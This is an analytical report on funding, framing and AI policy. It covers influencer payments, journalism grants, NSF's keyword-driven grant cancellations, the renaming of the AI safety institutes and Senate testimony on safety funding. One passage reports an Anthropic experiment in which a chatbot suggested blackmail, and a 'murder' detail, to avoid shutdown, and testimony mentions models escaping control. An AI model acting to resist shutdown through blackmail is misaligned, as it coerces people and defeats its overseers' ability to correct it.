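Payments to video creators bear more directly on framing. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency that worked for Build American AI offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The agency had approached Lorenz herself. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) criticizes the campaign for courting "left-of-center" influencers and says their audiences didn't know who was paying. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but the evidence for the payment offer comes from Lorenz's reporting.

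Safety groups pay creators too. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, which could mean job loss as well as catastrophe. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored one YouTube video that drew 1.6 million views, while the videos on its own channel together drew about 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content, or $1.2 million a year, which is a quarter of one percent of the amount Weiss-Blatt attributes to its network.

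The YouTube creator Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and few people watched it. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper, the video reached 10 million views. YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway, and nobody tested the two titles side by side. But creators clearly have an incentive to choose the more alarming word, whoever is paying them.

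The label "doomer industrial complex" affected how people retold the same reporting. This Week in Startups' newsletter item *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* used Sacks's phrase in the headline of its summary of the Post's story and said the videos were not about AI taking jobs. But the story mentions workplace automation as a subject for the fellows and describes one fellow whose videos are mainly about work.

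Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a group focused on fairness and accountability, told the Post that money for the rival camps had polarised policymakers. She said they now either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her version of the distraction argument blames spending by both sides.

### Paying for journalism

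The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the main channel through which safety-minded funders support newsrooms. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders. The Tarbell Fellowship places early-career reporters at outlets such as TIME and MIT Technology Review for nine months, with stipends of up to $50,000. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reported that Tarbell would spend $10 million by the end of 2027, partly on grants to newsrooms. Tarbell's pilot programme for newsrooms had a budget of $500,000.

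Critics see this as propaganda presented as respectable journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls it an "influence operation" and argues that readers of Bloomberg or WIRED cannot tell when a story exists because a donor thought it worth paying for. It also argues that whoever pays for a beat will eventually shape the coverage, even if no one dictates conclusions.

Some features of the programme limit that influence. Fellows work inside newsrooms that have their own editors, and anyone can look up Tarbell's donors. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for Tarbell's small grants, which include AI's effects on workers, its use by governments and militaries, and developments in China, but not extinction. Still, choosing subjects is a kind of framing, and this list puts accountability for the leading AI companies first.

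Disclosure beside the article would address much of the critics' complaint. The Post's story on creators disclosed the newspaper's content partnership with OpenAI. A similar line would be useful under articles in Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes the heads of Leading the Future complaining about a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down, and that force would include some of Tarbell's donors.

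AI companies also fund newsrooms. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft each promised five metropolitan news organisations and a few others $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their own software. The money is for using AI, not reporting on it, but a newspaper that depends on the funding might hesitate to investigate the donor.

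### What reaches research, and which came first

| Total | What it counts | Share that pays for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, $2.879 billion | Money linked to existential-risk work | At least 6–8% |
| Bull Moose Project, $43.7 billion | Grants for all causes, political gifts and pledges | At most 7% so far |
| Campaign Legal Center, over $180 million | Political gifts from both AI camps | None |
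| Leading the Future, over $140 million | Money the network says it raised | None |
| Tarbell, $10 million | Planned spending on journalism | None |

The payments came before the videos and articles they bought, but most of the wording was already in use, which suggests that the money did not create most of these frames. Andreessen's jibe about paid doomers dates from June 2023, two years before his firm helped launch Leading the Future. Schiff and Schiff were testing the theme of competition with China on state legislators in 2021. Warnings about extinction are also older than any fellowship for video creators.

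In these cases donors paid to spread views they already held, so their beliefs explain where the frames came from better than the money does. The money may still determine which frame people hear most often. Some creators presumably accepted Build American AI's $5,000 offers and others turned them down. A researcher could test the money's effect by comparing how the two groups talked about China before and after the offers, and whether their audiences' views changed.

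## What happened when governments changed their wording

Within a few months in 2025, American agencies searched their grants for words that the new administration disliked, and the United States and Britain each took "safety" out of the name of a government AI institute. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what happened before and after an abrupt change they didn't control.

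Governments usually change their priorities along with their wording, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The most useful cases are therefore those where a project's wording suggested a different subject from its real one. For example, a study of garden birds lost its grant in a purge of diversity programmes.

### A list made from keywords

In October 2024 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a report on the National Science Foundation, which provides about a quarter of federal funding for science and engineering research at American universities. They identified 3,483 of its grants, worth more than $2.05 billion, that in their view promoted diversity, equity and inclusion or "neo-Marxist perspectives".

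The staff started with every grant NSF had awarded between January 2021 and early April 2024. They counted the commonest words in the project descriptions, picked out those they associated with DEI and added terms from two published glossaries, which gave them 699 keywords and phrases. A computer program marked the grants that used them, and the staff then cut the number down in stages:

| Stage | Grants left |
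|---|---|
| All NSF grants in the period | 32,198 |
| Used at least one keyword | 29,099 |
| Used more than one | 25,981 |
| Passed a formula that looked for DEI phrases | 12,295 |
| Contained more than one such phrase | 6,580 |
| Left after a search for words with several meanings, such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Left after staff reviewed 1,461 grants individually | 3,483 |

Nine in ten NSF grants contained at least one keyword, because the keywords included "status", "historically", "political" and "women". Nearly all the selection therefore depended on the later filters, one of which removed research on the diversity of black holes from the list. Staff individually reviewed every grant above $1 million, but not 2,053 smaller ones, which make up 59% of the final list.

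Hicks (2025), in *Weaponized metascience*, noticed that the staff had twice removed grants with only one keyword, 3,118 the first time and 5,715 the second, although repeating the same filter should remove nothing. Hicks, who uses text mining to study science, called this a serious reporting error at best. It may have an innocent explanation, because between the two passes the staff applied a formula that accepted "cultural bias" but not "cultural" and "bias" separately. A grant with several keywords could then have been left with only one phrase that counted. Hicks's other objection is harder to answer. The staff claimed that NSF had chosen researchers for their ethnicity or politics over their talent, but their data did not include the lead researchers' names.

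Other people found mistakes by reading the grants. ProPublica found a study of mint plants that the staff had apparently flagged for "diversify", which referred to the plants, and "female", which referred to a scientist on the team. Darren Lipomi, a chemical engineer, found that the list included his project to help throat cancer patients recover from radiation. In *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander judged only about 40% of a random sample to be "woke". The Senate staff had removed only 31 of the 1,461 grants they reviewed, or 2%, so they must have used a much looser standard than Alexander.

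The largest grant on the list, more than $29 million, went to a centre at the University of Illinois that supplies computing for AI research. *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, by Carr and Manto, quotes the centre's director, William Gropp, who said he did not know why the grant was listed, "because we're an AI resource for the nation". He guessed that the reason was a plan to share computing power with minority-serving institutions and with states that usually get little research money. The proposal also linked a lack of diversity to bias in AI systems. The staff must have reviewed a grant that large individually and decided to keep it on the list.

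Many scientists had written the offending sentences because NSF asked for them. Since the 1990s its reviewers have considered a project's "broader impacts", and applicants can meet this criterion by bringing more women, minorities or disabled people into science. Cruz told Carr and Manto that such requirements divert money from needed research. He may be right that they cost something, but they also make a grant's wording a poor guide to its subject, because a cancer study and a diversity programme could contain the same sentence.

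The keywords also fit AI research badly. They include "biases" and "discriminate", which are ordinary technical terms in machine learning, where a neural network has "weights and biases" and a program learns to discriminate between cats and dogs. The list omits "fairness", the usual name in computer science for research on discrimination by AI, and any term for loss of control or extinction. In 2024 "woke" did not yet cover people who worry about AI catastrophe, and a search based on the list would have missed most of their work.

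### How much likelier a listed grant was to lose its money

In April 2025 NSF cancelled 1,041 grants, almost all of them on two Fridays a week apart. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated records that outside researchers had collected and found that 469 of the cancelled grants were on the Senate list and 572 were not. Dividing these numbers by the number of grants in each group gives a rough chance of cancellation:

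| Group | Grants the staff screened | Cancelled in April 2025 | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3,483 | 469 | 13.5% |
| Not on the list | 28,715 | 572 | 2.0% |

A listed grant was about 6.8 times as likely to be cancelled as an unlisted one. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the 572 unlisted grants that were cancelled began after April 2024, too late for the Senate staff to have screened them. If a quarter of them did, the unlisted rate falls to 1.5% and the ratio rises to 9. The ratio could also be lower, because NSF could only cancel grants that were still running, and the listed ones were newer on average. According to the Senate staff, DEI grants rose from 0.29% of those starting in 2021 to 27% of those starting in 2024. If every listed grant was still running but only half of the others were, the ratio would drop to 3.4. Schwartz (2025), in *National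 Science Foundation Cancels More Than 400 STEM Grants*, gives a slightly different count of over 1,100 cancellations, a little more than half of them on the list. That would make the ratio about 8.

Listed grants were clearly more likely to be cancelled, but 87% of them survived April, and most of the cancelled grants had never been on the list. The ratio also doesn't show whether NSF was reacting to the words or to the subjects. If Alexander's sample is a fair guide, about 1,400 of the listed grants really did concern diversity or something similar, and all 469 listed grants that NSF cancelled could have been among them. A better test would compare the cancellation rate of those 1,400 with that of the 2,000 or so that the staff had flagged by mistake. Similar rates would mean that NSF was reacting to the words.

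NSF's own account suggests that wording affected which grants it chose. According to Higher Ed Dive, NSF told a court in July 2026 that it had run search terms from the Senate report through an internal search tool and chosen grants "using general criteria" without assessing each one. It also used terms related to misinformation but did not list them. In April 2025, its website had told researchers that "there is not a list of words" to avoid.

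The search method explains some grant cancellations better than any policy does. Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech lost her grant for studying how bird feeders affect birds and the people who watch them. According to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, the word "diversity" appeared in her award only in connection with bird populations, though the project also tried to involve more disabled people and people of colour. Dayer had expected NSF to ask her, at most, to drop that part of the project. Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado lost a grant for work against internet censorship in China and Iran, even though the administration said it was defending free speech.

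The cancellations continued after April. By January 2026, NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants, a figure cited in *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). The paper also found that economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money were avoiding the flagged words. Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) put the money lost by March 2026 at $693 million. That total counts only money that NSF had awarded but not paid out, and excludes grants that NSF has since restored.

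### The AI projects that NSF cancelled

Of the 1,041 grants NSF cancelled in April 2025, 85 came from its computer science directorate, worth $44.6 million. Not all of them concerned AI. One researcher was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) reports that others were helping people recognise deepfakes, and that a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology wanted to design a tool to detect AI-made videos and photos. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) adds nearly two dozen projects on subjects such as disinformation, election security and the protection of computer-controlled machinery.

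Only 29 of the 85 cancelled computer science grants (34%) were on the Senate list, compared with 45% of all cancelled grants. The new rule against misinformation research probably explains part of the difference, since the list has no terms for it. Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025), in a student analysis of a later and larger set of 1,986 cancellations, found a similar pattern. Their own diversity keywords appeared in 68.3% of the cancelled grants overall but in 56.7% of those in computer science. They did not search the grants that NSF kept, so their figures can't show how much the keywords raised the risk of cancellation.

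Deepfake detection is also research on misuse, which concerns both safety and ethics researchers. The Rochester team might have kept its money if it had described its tool as a defence against fraud, but the description would also have had to be true. Similarly, Casey Fiesler's grant was for clearing up misconceptions about AI and teaching people how it works, which was also a priority of President Trump's education department.

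While NSF was cancelling these projects, the administration was protecting AI research in general. Its May 2025 budget proposal kept AI funding "at current levels" while marking other areas of science as low priority (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, for NPR). This is some of the best evidence that the description of AI research affected whether it kept its funding, because the government kept paying for work on making AI better but stopped paying for some work on the harm the same technology does.

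It is weaker evidence of displacement because NSF told the court that it had not moved the money from the cancelled grants to other projects.

### The administration's reasons and the courts

NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, gave the official reason on 18 April 2025, the day of the first wave. He wrote that efforts to bring more people into science should not favour some groups at the expense of others, and that NSF would stop funding research against misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran, boasted of 402 "wasteful DEI grants". According to the committee's release, *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, Cruz had praised the administration in February for "taking a sledgehammer to the radical left's woke nonsense".

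Panchanathan's statement made an exception that matters for AI, promising that NSF would keep funding research that focuses on characteristics such as race or sex when they are "intrinsic to the research question" and the work fits its priorities. A study of whether cancer software makes more mistakes for Black patients should easily meet the first condition, since nobody can answer that question without mentioning race. But an official has to read the proposal to see that, and NSF had decided not to read proposals one by one.

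Researchers at the University of California sued in *Thakur v. Trump*, arguing that the agencies violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing a point of view. On 23 June 2025 Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that made the agencies restore the grants while the case went on. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld part of the order and reversed part in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), finding that the cuts to NSF and humanities grants probably violated the First Amendment. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, so that finding stands, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

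A preliminary injunction does not settle a case, and both sides have asked Judge Lin to rule for them without a trial. The government's request is the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives a hearing date of 20 October. Its lawyers argue that the First Amendment does not apply to grants that researchers win in competition, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. The argument has some force, because a funder that picks winners has to prefer some subjects to others. But the agencies told the court in July that they had cut grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", conceding that officials did not always check what views a grant expressed.

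Researchers elsewhere have been less successful. On 18 June 2025, a group of educational and labour organisations challenged the NSF cancellations nationwide (*American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). That September, a judge refused to block the cuts for the time being. *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (Lakhani, 2025) reports that the cuts covered more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion. In a separate dispute over National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling against the agency's anti-DEI directives in August 2025, but decided that researchers who want their money back must go to a different court, which hears financial claims against the government. On 17 July 2026, a federal judge ruled that the administration cannot cancel existing grants because they no longer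 match a president's priorities.

Courts restored grants at the University of California but not at most other universities, so two teams that lost similar AI projects in the same week may have fared very differently that year. Comparing such teams would show how losing the money affected the research, apart from the effects of the hostile climate that everyone faced.

Newer disruptions are harder to track. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, claiming that the researchers had not disclosed foreign funding, though the researchers said they had received none. The projects covered a wide range of subjects, and Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, suspects that the university was the target because its staff had beaten the government in court. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and as of May 2026 NSF had not updated its own list of cancelled grants for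 almost a year, so a count of cancellations by keyword would miss these disruptions.

### Health grants that lost their words and kept their money

NIH handled some of its grants more subtly than NSF did. In March 2025 it told its officials to sort awards by the role DEI played in them. If an award contained DEI-related language but did not support DEI activities, the official was to ask the researcher for a version without that language, and the project could then continue.

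*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed 37,790 of these continuing awards. In 2024, the summaries of 5,461 of them contained at least one of 235 terms that NIH later used for screening. A year later, 39.7% of those summaries contained none of the terms. Only 0.08% had lost all their terms in the previous year, so researchers did not abandon these words gradually.

The edits also changed the government's statistics. NIH uses software to sort its grants into categories, and it reports the totals to Congress. One category is research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Among projects in that category that NIH continued to fund, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

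To find out whether the research had changed, Xie and colleagues gave a random sample of 50 projects that had dropped out to reviewers who could not see how NIH had classified them. The reviewers judged that 42 had met the category's definition in 2024. They also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects and found that 49 had reworded the aims that concerned the group. The research might have changed or only its description, and Xie and colleagues say they can't tell which from the edited record. Two of the three reviewers were coauthors of the study and all three knew its purpose, which may have influenced close calls.

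Rewording did not protect projects when officials objected to the people they studied. Awards that named sexual and gender minorities were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be terminated, even after Xie and colleagues controlled for the number of flagged terms, the type of grant and the funding institute.

The study is about medicine, but keyword counts of AI research can be wrong in the same way, because a fairness team can also relabel its work.

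### Two institutes that dropped "safety"

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both institutes had new names by the summer of 2025. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also share a new criminal misuse team with the interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

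Kyle was mostly right. The institute had tested models for help with weapons and hacking from the start. It gave up a smaller line of work on unequal treatment. Early in 2024, for example, its researchers had reported that language models gave young people different career advice depending on how wealthy their parents were. Research on how AI affects people continued under headings such as "human influence" and "societal resilience" in the agenda the institute published in May 2025.

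Research on loss of control grew after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. In July 2025, five months after the change, it opened the Alignment Project with about £15 million. The institute had also grown, to more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. If the word "safety" had attracted the money for catastrophic-risk research, removing it should have hurt that research. Ministers may have found the same work easier to defend as "security", but the growth began under the old name, so the new name can't explain all of it.

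The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was much smaller, with $10 million from Congress in 2024. NIST had brought together a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help the institute. The first change was to the agreement for these partners. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new version had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from them, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also left out earlier requests for work on discriminatory behaviour in AI models, and for tools to trace where content came from or label it as machine-made.

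On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. But he told it to keep testing models for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to keep making voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed such agreements in 2024, were still working with it in September 2025.

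| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Given up | Bias, freedom of speech | Fairness, labelling of AI-made content |
| Kept | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, agreements with developers |
| Added | Criminal misuse | Foreign AI systems, "ideological bias" |

Both governments gave up research on discrimination and kept research on weapons and hacking, which matches what they said they wanted. This suggests that the word "safety" mattered less than "fairness", the word that led to a subject being dropped.

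Testing chatbots for political slant returned as national security work when the company being tested was Chinese. In September 2025 the American centre published tests of DeepSeek's models that included how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Americans on both the left and the right had been running similar tests on chatbots since 2022.

NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, almost a year after the institute was renamed and 14 months after the new agreement. Dating the policy change from the consortium's new name would therefore have put it more than a year too late, and a comparison of projects before and after May 2026 would have shown little difference.

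### What the order on "woke AI" requires

President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a company that breaks them can be made to pay the cost of removing its model.

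The order does not ban the sale of "woke" chatbots to the public, and it does not apply to grants. A company can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as the instructions it gives the model, without having to reveal the model's inner workings. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

The order targets one of the three activities that people call "woke AI", the tuning of answers and pictures. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done. Measuring error rates is a different activity. The order's definition of DEI in AI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so a researcher could reasonably argue that testing for it helps agencies comply. Someone also has to work out how to measure neutrality, so the order could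 create demand for research on bias under a name that conservatives accept. But the order's title may influence appointees who approve grants more than its definitions do.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic caused a surge of alarm, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The legal definition did not change, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

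Federal documents now use "superintelligence" for all AI, including software that sorts mail, and not only for the far more capable systems the word usually refers to. The number of grant summaries that mention superintelligence will therefore rise steeply from October 2026, even if no agency funds a new project on such systems. Minority health research at NIH seemed to shrink for the same reason.

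The order changed a word and left the law as it was, so it would have been a clean natural experiment if it had not come with an accord that asks companies to act. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. If the companies spend more on safety research in 2027, the commitments and the September alarm will both be more likely causes than the new name.

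## What legislative testimony asked for and what was funded

American agencies can spend only what Congress gives them, so congressional records are another place to look for an effect of framing. A hearing has a title, a witness list and a transcript of what the witnesses asked for, and anyone can compare these with the budget laws that followed.

A request for research money has to get through several stages before it is funded. A member of Congress introduces a bill, which, if it passes, may authorise a sum for an agency to receive. The agency gets nothing until a separate appropriations law supplies the money, and the agency may then spend less than that law allows. In 2022 Congress authorised $81 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years, or about $16 billion a year. For 2026 it appropriated $8.75 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

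### The Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", the first hearing in its "Oversight of A.I." series. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the three witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. His question was close to a small test of framing.

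Of the three witnesses, only Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for research money. He wanted funding for short-term and long-term AI safety research, a safety review before release like the one for new drugs, and an agency to monitor products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Sam Altman wanted an agency to license powerful models, safety standards and independent audits. Senator Kennedy had asked for "reforms, regulations", which probably steered the answers towards rules.

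Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified at the second hearing, "Principles for Regulation", on 25 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows more interest in research funding, though the witnesses disagreed about how to get it.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He wanted compulsory safety tests, but said the science of testing was too immature to support them, so the government should pay to improve it. He suggested funding this work through NIST, the federal standards agency, and the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power and data for academics. The resource could fund research on testing that was independent of any company. He put biological and cyber misuse first, but thought the tests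 could also cover bias, misinformation and a model's ability to escape control. A budget for testing could therefore support research on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

Bengio asked for far more. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on AI safety as on making AI more capable. Some of the money would go to non-profit laboratories in several allied countries, so that if one government stopped being democratic, laboratories in the other countries could continue the work.

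Russell doubted that any government could afford this. He had seen estimates that $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build human-level AI, which he put at about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget. He proposed making companies pay for the research instead. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, its maker would have to withdraw it until the company could prove the problem would not recur. That threat would give companies a strong reason to learn how their systems work.

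Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that government had an obligation to invest in safety and compared the task to developing seat belts and air bags. The bill he and Senator Josh Hawley had just introduced would instead have denied AI companies the protection from lawsuits that social media companies have for what users post.

### Whose views the senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings in the series, which ran into 2024 and included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted passages of about three lines by theme to find beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated. The three she found were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because the alternative is Chinese values. Senators often dropped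 the witnesses' caveats. Altman said his tools might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet, while Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Her claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is too strong. Her table lists 17 witnesses at the first five hearings, eight of them from industry only. Marcus and Bengio, whom she places in both industry and academia, bring the count to ten. She also writes that ten of 16 witnesses were from industry, which doesn't match the total of 21.

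Leach argues that belief in inevitability discouraged senators from considering ways to slow AI down. Blumenthal did dismiss a pause as unrealistic, but he also proposed licences for high-risk development. Amodei warned in his written testimony that strict tests might slow AI substantially and that this might be necessary. Leach chose passages to illustrate themes and did not publish how often each theme occurred, so we can't tell from her study which view dominated.

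Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers more hearings in less depth. The industry group ran an AI topic model on testimony from 28 hearings that year and found that lawmakers' focus shifted from a new federal agency to rules for particular uses and harms. Montgomery had recommended the latter approach in May, and many companies preferred it. Neither study checked whether any request was funded.

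### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in late 2023. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the planned subjects, including copyright, the workforce and "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". The four senators, who made up the Senate AI Working Group, reported that more than 150 experts took part.

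The forum on doomsday scenarios, on 6 December 2023, had the most alarming title but a mixed guest list. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, names 15 participants besides Schumer. Bengio and Russell attended again. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Martin Casado attended for Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture firm.

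Other participants rejected the premise. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Omaar, representing a technology policy think tank, criticised talk of "God-like AI" in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Janet Haven, who runs the research group Data & Society, made a version of the distraction argument in her *Written Statement* (2023), saying that the best way to deal with theoretical future risks is to deal with the ways AI harms Americans now.

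Schumer told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than some experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The first two points of agreement in his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) were that AI could do both good and harm and that competition among open-source developers might improve safety.

Senator Schumer hosted another forum that day, on national security. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) lists the need for more money for research, development and purchases of defence AI as that forum's second point of agreement. The two forums had the same hosts, but a call for money was near the top of the list only for national security. The frame may not explain this difference, because the participants also differed and the defence industry sells products that a government can buy.

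### Ten million dollars for a safety institute

A month after the forum on doomsday, four senators asked the appropriations subcommittee for $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, in a letter that Senator Young's office published. Accounts of who signed it differ. Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) names the four forum hosts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* replaces Schumer with Maria Cantwell, who then chaired that committee. In both accounts, at least three of the signatories had hosted the forum.

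The letter used a different frame. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), the senators argued that the United States needed the institute to keep its lead in setting international safety standards, which would affect who dominated the market. NIST would spend the money on staff, testing environments and joint research.

Ripon Advance reported that President Biden signed the spending package on 9 March 2024. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* described the funding as a "down payment" of "up to" $10 million, which guaranteed no minimum.

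The money came about ten months after Marcus's request, seven and a half months after Amodei's and three months after the forum. This is the best candidate for a case where testimony influenced a research budget. But the Biden administration had announced the institute at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, before the doomsday forum met, so the senators were funding a body the administration already backed. The sum was also far smaller than those the witnesses had discussed. Matching industry's spending, as Bengio wanted, would have cost about $120 billion a year if Russell's estimate was right, or 12,000 times the institute's funding.

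### From safety to winning the race

In their May 2024 roadmap, the four forum hosts recommended a larger sum, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence, but Congress has provided far less.

A more modest request also failed at first. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund all of NIST's proposed AI work for the next year (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The leaders included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, and BSA, a trade association for software companies. Groups with very different views of AI risk could support research on testing together. But Congress did not agree on a new budget for 2025 and instead passed a stopgap law for the whole year, which mostly continued existing funding.

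The framing had changed by 8 May 2025, when Ted Cruz, the new chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were company executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the computing firm CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. They mainly wanted faster permits for power and data centres, and export rules that would let them sell abroad. Altman, who in 2023 had asked for an agency with the power to take away licences, now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership.

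Congress still funded safety testing. The budget it passed in January 2026 sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute. It also gives $30 million to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. According to Federal Budget IQ, the package passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. The Senate Appropriations Committee presented it as a rejection of President Trump's proposed cuts to science.

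Two Congresses, one with a Democratic Senate and one under full Republican control, set the same $10 million ceiling for the institute, although its name included "safety" under the first and "standards and innovation" under the second. This suggests that the label did not matter much to appropriators.

NIST's total budget is a worse guide. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for the increase, says the budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. But part of that increase went to projects that members of Congress chose for their own states, and the previous year's stopgap had funded none of these projects. ARI, which wants safeguards on AI, praised the new funding as a way to keep the country at the forefront of the technology.

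The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, six months after Amodei's testimony. The $30 million came two years later, around when he had predicted that AI could make biological attacks much easier. A federal task force had estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, so $30 million is about 7% of the average annual cost. Academics can also use the pilot for work unrelated to safety.

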